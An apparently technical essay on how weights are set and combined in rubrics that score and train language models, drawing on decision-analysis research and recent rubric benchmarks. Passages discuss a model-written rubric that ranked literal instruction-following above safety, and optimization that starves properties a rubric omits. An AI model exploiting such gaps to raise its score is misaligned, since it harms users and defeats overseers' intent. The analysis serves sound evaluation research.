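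One participant's answers implied two different weights for distance to work. The participant said that lowering the rent to €1,000 was as good as the full improvement in distance to work, and that lowering it to €1,200 was as good as the full improvement in distance to the shops. Given how this person valued different rents, these answers give distance to work 42% of the weight of rent, and distance to the shops 25%. But the person also said that moving from 15 km to 10 km from work was as good as the full improvement in distance to the shops. That makes distance to work twice as important as distance to the shops, or 50% of the weight of rent.

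The averages for all participants differed in the directions that anchoring predicts:

| Criterion, by the participant's own ranking | Adjusting the most important criterion | Matching the least important criterion | Both sets of answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

These differences are small, but for one participant the weight of the middle criterion differed by 0.66. Sun and colleagues also used each person's two sets of weights to rank five simulated apartments, and repeated this with 100 sets of apartments. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.69, so roughly 15% of pairs of apartments changed order.

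The last column comes from the best–worst trade-off method, which finds the weights that best fit both sets of answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method reduces anchoring because the two errors are in opposite directions. This is plausible, but nobody knows the participants' true weights, and a compromise between two sets of answers will usually fall between them whether or not it is more accurate. With three criteria, the method also has to give the least important one the same weight as in the second column of numbers, so the experiment couldn't test whether it corrects that weight.

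### Disagreement between methods

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, had 407 people, mostly students, compare three jobs that they were considering or found relevant to their careers. Each person chose two to five criteria and weighted them with five methods. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of participants and gave the same complete ranking for 56%. For almost a third of participants, therefore, the job ranked first depended on the method, even with only three jobs to choose from.

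Much of the disagreement seems to come from the numbers each method suggests. SMART gives the least important criterion 10 points and works upwards, while swing weighting works downwards from 100. In the experiment, 44% of participants used only multiples of ten with SMART, and 62% did so with swing weighting. Pöyhönen gives the example of someone who scores four criteria 10, 20, 40 and 70 with SMART and then 70, 80, 90 and 100 with swing weighting. The order is the same, but the top criterion gets half of the total weight with SMART and 29% with swing weighting.

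Verbal labels cause a similar problem. In the analytic hierarchy process, people can answer each comparison with a phrase such as "strongly more important". Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen made this phrase mean a ratio of 5 for some participants and 2.33 for others. The two groups chose it at similar rates, in 22% and 18% of comparisons, though they should have used it differently if they were paying attention to the numbers. The designer's table for converting phrases to ratios therefore had a large effect on the weights. Rubrics with labels, such as those of Gunjal and colleagues, also depend on a table that converts labels to numbers.

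An earlier comparison by Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) included a method called pricing out, in which people state how much money a change in each criterion is worth. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, the weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from SMART, swing weighting or trade-off questions. The weights from SMART and swing weighting had the highest correlation. But highly correlated weights can still differ greatly. Weights of 0.03, 0.27 and 0.70 correlate almost perfectly with weights of 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36, though the first set gives one criterion almost no weight and the weights in the second are nearly equal.

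### Evidence from rubrics for language models

Recent work on rubrics has measured several kinds of disagreement similar to disagreement about weights. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed on the better report 71.4% of the time. The experts may have weighted the same qualities differently or disagreed about which report had them.

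*Autorubric* (2026) reports how often two language-model judges gave the same verdict on criteria of different weights. Cohen's kappa was 0.48 for criteria with a weight of 1, 0.57 for a weight of 2 and 0.53 for a weight of 3. The judges agreed least about the least important criteria, but they were using existing weights rather than setting them.

*RubricBench* (2026) describes a model-written rubric that put following the user's literal instructions above safety, which led to accepting content that broke the safety policy. Overall, Gemini chose the better of two responses 83% of the time with human-written rubrics and 54% of the time with model-written ones. The two kinds of rubric may differ in their criteria as well as their priorities, so this gap doesn't measure errors in weighting.

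None of these results shows how much experts differ over the weight of the same criterion, or whether language models have a splitting bias when they assign weights. Both would be easy to test by having several physicians independently weight the same finished rubric, and having a model weight safety and completeness once as two criteria and once divided into nine.

### Correctives

The most direct remedy for the 24-to-10 problem is to set weights from the top down. The writer first divides 100 points between safety and completeness, then divides completeness's share among its eight details. Adding a ninth detail then reduces the weights of the other eight but not the weight of safety. Marttunen and colleagues report that some analysts also hide the details until people have weighted the main objectives.

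Top-down weighting can produce the opposite error. If one group has two criteria and another has five, and all seven are equally important, the second group should get 5/7 of the weight. People may instead give the two groups similar shares, so each criterion in the smaller group gets too much. Marttunen and colleagues call this the asymmetry bias. They examined 103 sets of weights from decisions with groups of unequal size, and in 71% of them, criteria in the smallest group had more weight on average than those in the largest. Some of these participants may have cared more about the criteria in the smaller group. But a rubric writer should look at the weights of single criteria as well as the group totals, and reconsider whichever seems wrong.

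Consistency checks use extra questions to find answers that conflict, as the participant's three answers about apartments did. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, the inconsistency of trade-off answers, measured on an index from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 with three criteria to 0.29 with five. Passing such a check proves little, because the 36 people whose trade-off answers were perfectly consistent had all rated their criteria as equally important, which is an easy way to avoid contradictions. Pöyhönen recommends checking for the splitting bias itself by dividing a criterion, asking for the weights again and having the person resolve any difference. The evidence for this is weak. In a preliminary experiment with small groups, learning more about the method reduced the bias.

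Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also recommend using several weighting methods. If every method ranks the same response higher, the choice of method doesn't matter for that comparison. If the rankings differ, the writer knows which weights need more thought. Averaging the results is harder to justify, since it doesn't remove an error that the methods share.

Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron proposed a simpler approach in 1994, called SMARTER. People only rank the criteria, and a formula supplies the weights. With *n* criteria, the one in position *i* gets

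$$w_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=i}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

SMARTER uses the average of all the weights that fit a person's ranking of the criteria. Because people only rank the criteria, it avoids the problem of their choosing round numbers that show only an order. In the experiment on jobs, SMARTER put the same job first as each of direct weighting, SMART, swing weighting and trade-off questions for 76% to 78% of participants. Those four methods agreed with one another slightly more often, for 80% to 86% of participants.

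But rank-based weights build the splitting bias into the formula. As Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out in *Notes*, the weights can change when someone divides a criterion, even if the person's ranking is consistent. If a physician ranks safety above completeness, safety gets 0.75 of the weight. If the physician instead ranks safety above each of the eight details that make up completeness, the details together get 0.69 and safety gets only 0.31, almost the same balance as 24 to 10.

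Ranking the two topics first and then dividing the weight of completeness equally among its details would keep safety at 0.75. Each detail would get about 0.03, or 0.4 points on a scale where safety is worth 10. The number of details would no longer affect the balance between safety and completeness, but the 3-to-1 ratio between them would come from the formula rather than the physician.

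## Statistical and mathematical results on when rough weights are good enough

A physician who takes weights from a ranking formula has no reason to think that safety deserves exactly three times the weight of completeness. But the exact ratio may not matter, because very different weights often produce nearly the same scores. This is the strongest argument for simple sums, and it works best when responses that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others. Training can remove that pattern.

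### Equal and random weights

In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared several ways of predicting known outcomes, such as students' grades, from a handful of measurements. Dawes reports their results in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A proper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are fitted to predict the outcome as well as possible. An improper one gets its weights some other way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal. Dawes and Corrigan also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, requiring only that each weight have the right sign. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

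| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new data | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges every time. Equal weights beat fitted ones on new data in two of the three cases, because weights fitted to a small sample also fit its random variation. Dawes says that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per measurement before they predict better than equal ones.

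Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to show that equal weights lose little even when the best weights are known. If the measurements are uncorrelated and their best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, Wainer calculated that giving each a weight of 0.5 loses 1/96 of the outcome's variance per measurement. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, note that this estimate is wrong. The error in each weight lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and its average square is 1/48, twice Wainer's figure. With two measurements, the total loss is still only about 4%.

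One set of weights can closely reproduce the scores from another. This is the finding that carries over to rubrics, since a rubric score has no later grade to check it against.

### Why different weights agree

Suppose a rubric has two criteria, and a statistician rescales the scores on each so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *r* be the correlation between the two criteria across a set of responses. If one writer uses weights *a* and *b* and another uses *c* and *d*, the correlation between their total scores is

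$$\rho=\frac{ac+bd+r(ad+bc)}{\sqrt{(a^2+b^2+2rab)(c^2+d^2+2rcd)}}$$

The numerator is the covariance of the two totals, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives the same result for weights that sum to 1.

Now let the writers have opposite priorities, with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Their totals are

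$$S=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+0.3(x_1-x_2)\qquad T=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)-0.3(x_1-x_2)$$

Both totals contain the response's average level. They disagree only about whether to add or subtract a multiple of the difference between the criteria. The average has a variance of (1 + *r*)/2, the disputed part has a variance of 0.18(1 − *r*), and the two parts are uncorrelated. The formula therefore becomes

$$\rho=\frac{(1+r)/2-0.18(1-r)}{(1+r)/2+0.18(1-r)}=\frac{0.32+0.68r}{0.68+0.32r}$$

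| Correlation between criteria | (0.8, 0.2) against (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.2) against equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | −0.04 | 0.69 |
| −0.9 | −0.74 | 0.36 |

When the two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, responses differ mostly in overall quality. The part of the score that the writers share has eight times the variance of the part they dispute, so even writers with opposite priorities mostly agree. When the correlation is −0.5, a response that is good on one criterion tends to be bad on the other, so the writers' scores are almost unrelated.

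Longer rubrics leave more room for disagreement. McClelland quotes a formula by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth (1975) for *k* criteria that all correlate equally with one another. The squared correlation between an equally weighted sum and a sum with any other nonnegative weights is at least

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

For 11 criteria, this guarantees a correlation of 0.74 if *r* is 0.5, but only 0.30 if *r* is 0. The worst case is an evaluator who cares about only one criterion. The physician in the chest-tightness example comes close to this, valuing the emergency call at 100 and everything else at a few points.

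### Sums in place of interacting preferences

A sum can also approximate a formula in which criteria interact. Dawes and Corrigan included an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people estimated the value of ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and grayness. The true value was calculated by multiplying each pair of features and adding the three products. No feature contributed anything by itself, yet an equally weighted sum of the features correlated 0.97 with the true values. Dawes explains that the value always rose with each feature, whatever the levels of the other two, and that sums approximate such relationships well.

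The same formula gives a lower correlation for yes-or-no criteria. Suppose a response that meets none, one, two or three criteria has a value of 0, 0, 1 or 3. If all eight combinations are equally common, the correlation between this value and an equally weighted sum is 0.89. This is still high, even though the sum gives equal credit for the first and third criteria met, which actually add 0 and 2 to the value.

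Simulations of real decisions also suggest that a simple sum can be good enough. In *Simplified approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty* (1995), replacing a full utility function with a simple sum barely changed the ranking of uncertain options. Getting the utility function for each criterion right mattered far more. Durbach (2003), in *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making*, tested sums against preferences that followed the multiplicative form and concluded that simplifying the preferences did less harm than simplifying the uncertainty about outcomes. Stewart, in *Dealing with Uncertainties in MCDA*, suggests that the much easier judgments a sum requires may make up for its bias.

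Stewart (1996) simulated a decision maker with additive preferences over an ideal list of criteria, and an analyst who left some criteria out, mixed some together or received inconsistent answers. Weighted sums still identified the ideal ranking well if these faults were moderate and the analyst carefully modeled how the value of an improvement changes with the level already reached. Yes-or-no criteria cannot represent that change in value.

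These results support using a weighted sum when interactions between criteria change only how much meeting a criterion improves a response, not whether it does. In the multiplicative form, meeting a criterion never lowers the total, so a sum's agreement with that form is no evidence that a sum works for criteria like lifestyle advice, which improves some responses and harms others.

### Ranking responses and choosing the best one

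Rough weights may not pick the best option even when their totals correlate highly with the true totals, because a correlation measures agreement across all the options. Stillwell and Edwards give an example with eight imaginary cars scored on four criteria, where the buyer's true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Four cars remain after the buyer rules out those that are worse than another car on every criterion. Across these four, totals from equal weights correlate 0.90 with the true totals, but equal weights pick a car worth 65.1 to the buyer instead of one worth 78.7, a loss of 17%.

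An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Nobody should choose a dominated option, and the options left after removing them form the Pareto frontier. Along this frontier, improving on one criterion means getting worse on another, so criteria that are positively correlated in the full set are often negatively correlated there. Stillwell and Edwards report a 1973 simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options, five criteria and true weights of 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. The table shows how closely totals computed with other weights correlated with totals computed with the true weights.

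| Weights used | All 1,000 options | The 100 undominated options |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 0.970 | 0.959 |
| All equal | 0.752 | 0.514 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.335 | −0.157 |

McClelland calculated how much value is lost by choosing with the wrong weights. Suppose the undominated options lie on a quarter circle, so that *x*₁² + *x*₂² = 1, and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The best option is (0.95, 0.32), with a value of 0.79. Equal weights select (0.71, 0.71), with a value of 0.71, and reversed weights select (0.32, 0.95), with a value of 0.47. On this frontier the criteria correlate at −0.93, and equal weights explain 12% of the variance in true value, yet they lose only 10% of the attainable value. A correlation with true value can therefore make rough weights look worse than they are, as here, or better, as with the cars.

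Training is more like choosing than ranking because it keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores highest. At first, some responses in a group may be better on nearly every criterion, and any sensible weights reinforce them. Once the policy has made all the improvements that don't make any criterion worse, improving on one criterion means doing worse on another. In a response of limited length, for example, a longer list of questions leaves less room to explain causes.

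Learning one dominant criterion can have a similar effect. Weights of 100, 6, 1 and −4 for the chest-tightness rubric mislead training once every response urges the call, but a test on responses from the untrained model might not reveal this. If all 16 combinations of criteria are equally common, scores from these weights have a correlation of 0.999 with the physician's values, but only 0.40 among the eight combinations that include the call.

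Weights matter less when the criteria don't compete. If one response can fully meet every criterion, any set of positive weights gives it the highest score. The weights then affect only the order in which the policy learns to meet the criteria, unless training stops early.

### Weights from a ranking of criteria

In Seaver's simulation, weights that ranked the criteria in the right order stayed accurate even among undominated options. McClelland likewise found that if the order is right, errors in the weights usually reduce the value obtained only slightly. For options on the quarter circle, when a criterion's true weight is 0.25, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 preserves at least 95% of the attainable value.

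Stillwell and Edwards tested this idea on seven plans for desegregating schools in Los Angeles, which they scored on 144 measures using weights from members of the school board. Totals from rank-based weights correlated at 0.98 or higher with those from the board members' own weights, while totals from equal weights correlated at 0.92 or lower. The same plan scored highest under every method. In McClelland's account of a study of 24 cars, rank-based weights led to the best car, worth 68 points, while equal weights led to one worth 59.

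*Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) compared three formulas that turn a ranking into weights. All three were surprisingly good at finding the best option, and the rank order centroid, which SMARTER uses, was the most accurate. The table applies four such formulas to the chest-tightness rubric. Rank sum gives the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, rank reciprocal gives them 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and sum reciprocal combines the two.

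| Formula | Call | Causes | Questions | Lifestyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Rank order centroid | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Only the centroid weights score a response that meets just the emergency-call criterion above one that meets the other three. Ranking the criteria correctly doesn't determine whether one outweighs several others combined, which is the most important question for this rubric.

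Which formula appears best depends on the weights it is compared with. Barron and Barrett's simulations generated the "true" weights artificially. As *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights* points out, a person's real weights are unknown and may not exist. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared formulas with a large sample of weights that people had stated, and sum reciprocal came closest on average. But if people spread their weights too evenly, as some experiments suggest, a formula can match their stated weights more closely than it matches what they value.

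### Responses that no weights can choose

Sometimes the problem is the sum itself. Suppose a patient asks what a diagnosis means, and the judge scores responses from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for readability. An accurate response that is too technical for the patient to follow scores (1, 0). An easy-to-read response that is entirely wrong scores (0, 1). A third response, roughly right and fairly readable, scores (0.45, 0.45).

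If accuracy has a weight of *w* and readability 1 − *w*, the three responses score *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the balanced response never scores highest. In a GRPO group with one response of each kind, the mean is 0.483 whatever the weights are. The balanced response scores below this mean, so training always makes it less likely. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 0, 0 and about 0.20, so the balanced response scores highest.

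A weighted sum can select only options on the outer edge of the set. The balanced response lies inside the straight line between the two extremes, so no value of *w* selects it. If it scored (0.55, 0.55), it would lie outside that line, and any *w* between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

Small changes in a weight can have no effect over a wide range and then a very large effect at a threshold. McClelland gives a real example from the 1970s, when experts rated 80 kinds of handgun bullet for the Denver police on how well they stopped an attacker and how rarely they caused severe injury. Dawes counts eight undominated bullets, but McClelland found that a weighted sum could select only three. Their scores for stopping power and low injury, on scales from 0 to 1, were (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). Raising the weight of stopping power from 0.53 to 0.55 switches the choice from the second bullet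 to the third, the most injurious of the three.

Alternating between the two extreme responses would not give any patient a balanced answer. Half of the policy's answers would be accurate and the other half readable, so it would average 0.5 on each criterion, better than the balanced response's 0.45. But each patient reads only one answer, which is either incomprehensible or wrong. Patients would mind that no answer is both accurate and readable, while an evaluator whose preferences satisfied additive independence would not.

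The order of the calculations therefore matters. Multiplying the policy's two averages gives 0.25, which makes the mixture look better than the balanced response. Multiplying the scores within each response and then averaging gives 0. A minimum standard applied to averages has the same weakness, since the mixture passes a requirement of 0.4 on each criterion although each of its responses fails it.

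With yes-or-no verdicts, every undominated response gets the top score under some set of weights. The writer can give equal weight to every criterion that response meets and none to the rest. Another response can then match its score only by meeting all the same criteria. The difficulty in the diagnosis example comes from partial credit. However, choosing weights this way requires the writer to know in advance which response is best.

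### Properties the rubric leaves out

Dawes and Corrigan concluded that good predictions depend on choosing the right variables and then adding them up. A rubric that leaves out something important doesn't have the right variables, and better weights can't fix that.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied such omissions mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another. A machine maximises an objective that rewards only some of the attributes. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute and score higher. Every omitted attribute is therefore at its minimum when the score is at its maximum.

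Suppose a response has room for 300 words on three topics, and the value of each topic is the square root of the number of words it gets. The rubric rewards explaining causes and listing questions but has no criterion for explaining why the call is urgent. Suppose also that training fills the unused space before it cuts anything.

| Stage | Words on causes, questions, urgency | Rubric score | Value |
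|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36, 36, 36 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| Space is full | 132, 132, 36 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Rubric score is at its maximum | 150, 150, 0 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Best possible response | 100, 100, 100 | 20.0 | 30.0 |

The rubric score rises throughout, but the value rises and then falls. The trained policy is still better than the untrained one, so a serious omission doesn't always make training harmful overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which endless optimization makes the true value arbitrarily low, which requires that the value have no lower limit. If each topic's value were the logarithm of its word count, the total would fall without limit as the explanation of urgency approached zero words.

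The argument doesn't depend on how the objective combines the rewarded attributes. Multiplying the scores for causes and questions would also lead to 150 words on each and none on urgency.

Its assumptions don't hold for every property a rubric omits. A polite tone may take no more words than a rude one, so removing it would do little to raise the score. Some omitted properties also help with the rewarded ones. For example, understanding the patient's situation improves both the explanation and the questions. Training also usually stops well before the reward reaches its maximum, and it often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. The properties most at risk are those that use up space or effort without helping to meet any criterion.

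Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do better by updating the objective as optimization proceeds. Rezaei and colleagues apply the same idea to rubrics by adding criteria during training, but their method can add a missing property only if the model comparing the responses detects a difference in that property.

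## Tests of weighted rubrics against human preferences on fixed responses

A developer can test a rubric before training a model on it. People compare existing responses in pairs and choose the better one in each, and a judge scores the same responses with the rubric. The rubric's preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response people chose gets the higher score.

### Pairs that the rubric leaves undecided

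If one response meets every criterion the other meets and at least one more, it scores higher under any positive weights. The weights matter only when each response is better on some criterion. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to get to campus. Response A compares walking with taking the bus, and response B briefly recommends one option.

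| Criterion | Met by | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Response A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weights, and B wins by the same margin under the second. A rubric that lists these criteria without weights doesn't support either verdict.

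Pan and colleagues therefore consider every set of weights that the rubric's writer would accept, which they call the admissible weights *W*. Let *x*ₖ be 1 if criterion *k* favors A, −1 if it favors B and 0 if the responses are equal on it. Response A wins only if

$$\min_{w\in W}\sum_k w_kx_k>0$$

and B wins only if the maximum of the same sum is below zero. In other words, a winner counts only if every admissible weighting agrees on it. Otherwise the rule names no winner. Narrowing the set of admissible weights can settle more pairs but never reverses a pair that is already settled. For the chest-tightness rubric, a writer could say only that the emergency call outweighs the other three criteria combined. That would be enough to rank the response with only the call above the response with everything else.

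Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called TradeoffBench to test whether language-model judges name winners that a rubric doesn't support. A program generated pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, and checked them on five yes-or-no criteria. In the main test, the judges saw only which answer was better on each criterion, so they couldn't misread an answer. The researchers told them to name a winner only if no criterion favored the other answer, and not to use weights, priorities or majority votes.

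Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, gave the right verdict on all 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they named an unsupported winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Many of these choices changed when Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the responses. In all 577 cases where the models chose the same response in both orders, that response won on more criteria.

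Reasoning nearly eliminated this error. In a test covering every possible pattern of five criteria, three models with reasoning turned on named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments.

But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, in both orders, without a rule for resolving conflicts. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, and in 119 of those 176 it stated no trade-off to justify its choice. It named a winner 5% of the time when each response won on one criterion, 66% when the criteria split two to one, and 96% when they split four to one. When the split was uneven, it never named the response that won on fewer criteria.

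This result gives reason for caution about implicit aggregation, whose main advantage is letting a judge count one essential criterion more than several minor ones combined. On these tasks, the judge made the same choices that equal weights would have produced. A judge might treat a missing emergency call differently from a missing keyword in an arithmetic answer.

### Criterion ratings from people

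In the HUMAINE dataset, people compare language models on task performance, on communication style, on interaction, and on trust, ethics and safety. They also choose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues report how often each of several rules disagrees with the overall choice in 30,425 comparisons. Subtracting one rule's totals from another's gives the breakdown below, which covers the comparisons in which the person chose an overall winner and one model won on more criteria.

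| Criteria for and against the leading model | Comparisons | Person chose the other model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more for, none against | 22,437 | 196 | 0.9% |
| Three for, one against | 723 | 28 | 3.9% |
| Two for, one against, one equal | 2,002 | 263 | 13.1% |

An equally weighted sum always picks the leading model, so it matches people's choices in 98% of these comparisons. But 89% of the comparisons contain no conflict between criteria, and any positive weights would do equally well on those. In the other 11%, equal weights match 89% of choices. The table leaves out conflicts in which each model won on the same number of criteria, because equal weights give a tie.

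In the same totals, when only the trust, ethics and safety criterion favored one model and the other three criteria favored the other, people preferred the model favored on safety in 14 of 225 cases, or 6.2%. When the lone criterion was a different one, people preferred the model it favored in 14 of 498 cases, or 2.8%. Some people may give safety extra weight, though the numbers are small. The ratings also don't record how large a difference was, so a slightly less careful answer counts the same as a dangerous one.

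The MultiPref dataset has four people rate each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then choose the better response overall. Pan and colleagues used it to test what happens when one person's criterion ratings are used in place of another's. They named a winner only when no criterion favored the other response, so any positive weights would have picked the same winner. The winner differed from a rater's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%) when they used that rater's own criterion ratings, and in 780 (28.8%) when they used the average of the other three raters' ratings. The gap was similar when they used a single other rater instead of the average.

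The 0.6% may make the rubric look better than it is, because someone who likes a response overall may rate it higher on every criterion. But the 780 errors show that a rubric can fail for reasons unrelated to its weights. A judge, like the other raters, supplies verdicts on someone else's behalf. If its verdict on which response is more truthful differs from the evaluator's, no positive weights can correct a comparison in which the judge's verdicts on the criteria don't conflict with one another.

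Raters can also agree on how two responses compare on every criterion and still disagree about which is better, in which case no single set of weights can match all their choices. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in judging, all seven human raters found one response more cautious and the other more direct, but two preferred the cautious response and five the direct one. Pan and colleagues found 23 conflicting pairs in MultiPref for which all four raters agreed on the direction of every difference. In seven of these, some raters preferred one response and some the other.

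### Fitting weights to a few answers

When evaluators can't state limits on the weights, researchers can infer them from the evaluators' choices. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four of each rater's early comparisons in which the criteria conflicted. For 78 of the raters, they found weights that reproduced those choices.

This is weak evidence that the raters' values were additive. Fourteen of the 78 gave no answer that restricted the weights, and the 80 raters made only 164 choices that did, about two each. A single choice of this kind always fits some weights, because the chosen response is better on at least one criterion and nearly all the weight can go on that criterion.

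An evaluator whose criteria interact can easily pass such a test. For example, no weighted sum can reproduce the physician's invented values for the chest-tightness rubric. The 16 possible responses form 54 pairs in which each response meets a criterion the other misses and the physician prefers one of them. If an analyst picks four of these pairs at random, there is a 97% chance that some set of positive weights fits all four preferences. In 37 of the 54 pairs, only one response urges the emergency call, and a large weight for the call explains the physician's choice. To detect the interaction, the analyst has to draw two pairs with conflicting preferences, such as one where the physician prefers causes to questions when neither response urges the call, and one where the physician prefers questions to causes when both do.

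Failing the test wouldn't prove that the criteria interact either, since a rater may be inconsistent. Interaction and inconsistency are hard to distinguish in MultiPref because it records only differences between responses. Raters mark harmlessness as equal whether both responses are safe or both are dangerous, though helpfulness may matter much less when both are dangerous.

Predicting new choices is a harder test. The fitted weights predicted a winner in 110 later comparisons that the criteria alone did not decide. Raters chose a winner in 106 of these, and in 16 (15%) they chose the other response, compared with 0.7% when the criteria did not conflict. The 16 errors could come from interactions between criteria, poorly determined weights or careless answers. Allowing up to eight comparisons per rater raised the number of raters whose answers fit no weights from two to four, but barely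 changed the error rate on the comparisons that the weights newly decided.

### Weights from comparisons between criteria

Language models can also compare the criteria themselves. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, which adapts the analytic hierarchy process.

1. A model sees the user's prompt and the whole rubric, and says which of two criteria is more important or that neither is. It does this for every pair, in both orders. A preference counts only if both orders agree.
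2. The method enters the answers in a matrix. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ is a fixed number α greater than 1 if criterion *i* is more important than *j*, 1/α if it is less important, and 1 otherwise.
3. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the list of positive numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant:

$$Aw=\lambda_{\max}w,\qquad \sum_k w_k=1$$

4. If the answers are perfectly consistent, every *a*ᵢⱼ equals *w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ and λ equals the number of criteria, *K*. Inconsistency makes λ larger, which gives the consistency index:

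$$CI=\frac{\lambda_{\max}-K}{K-1}$$

5. Dividing the index by its average for random matrices of the same size gives the consistency ratio. If the ratio is above a threshold, the model sees its earlier answers and reasons and compares every pair again. The new answers replace the old ones only if they lower the ratio.

If α is 3 and the model ranks the emergency call above causes, causes above questions, and the call above questions, the index is 0.07. The index is above zero because the first two comparisons imply a ratio of 9 between the call and questions, but the matrix has a ratio of 3. If the model instead ranks questions above the call, the rankings form a cycle, the index rises to 0.67, and the three weights are equal.

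When the answers form a ranking without ties, each weight is α raised to the power 2/*K* times the next one. The weights then depend only on the ranking and α, as in the rank-based formulas that decision analysts use. For the four chest-tightness criteria, two values of α give these weights:

| α | Call | Causes | Questions | Lifestyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.158 | 0.092 |
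| 4 | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 |

The call outweighs the other three criteria combined when α is 4 but not when it is 3. The model's answers cannot show which value is right, because the model never compares one criterion with several others combined. Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark.

The model is also asked a slightly different question from the one that elicits a swing weight. The instructions define a criterion's importance as how much credit a response should lose for failing it, which is close to asking about the gain from worst to best. But they forbid guessing what the responses contain, so the model can't adjust the weight according to whether a failing response leaves out a dose or recommends a tenfold overdose.

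Yang and colleagues compared weighting methods on six benchmarks, using the same criteria and verdicts for every method. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher. Direct weights come from asking a model for all the weights at once. The overlap method, from earlier work, gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated with each other, regardless of their importance.

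| Benchmark | Equal | Direct | Overlap | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

Pairwise comparison beats equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The overlap method achieves more than half of the average gain without judging importance, so much of the benefit may come from reducing double counting. The instructions for pairwise comparison also include ranking duplicate criteria lower. JudgeBench provides little evidence about human preferences because its labels record which response is correct.

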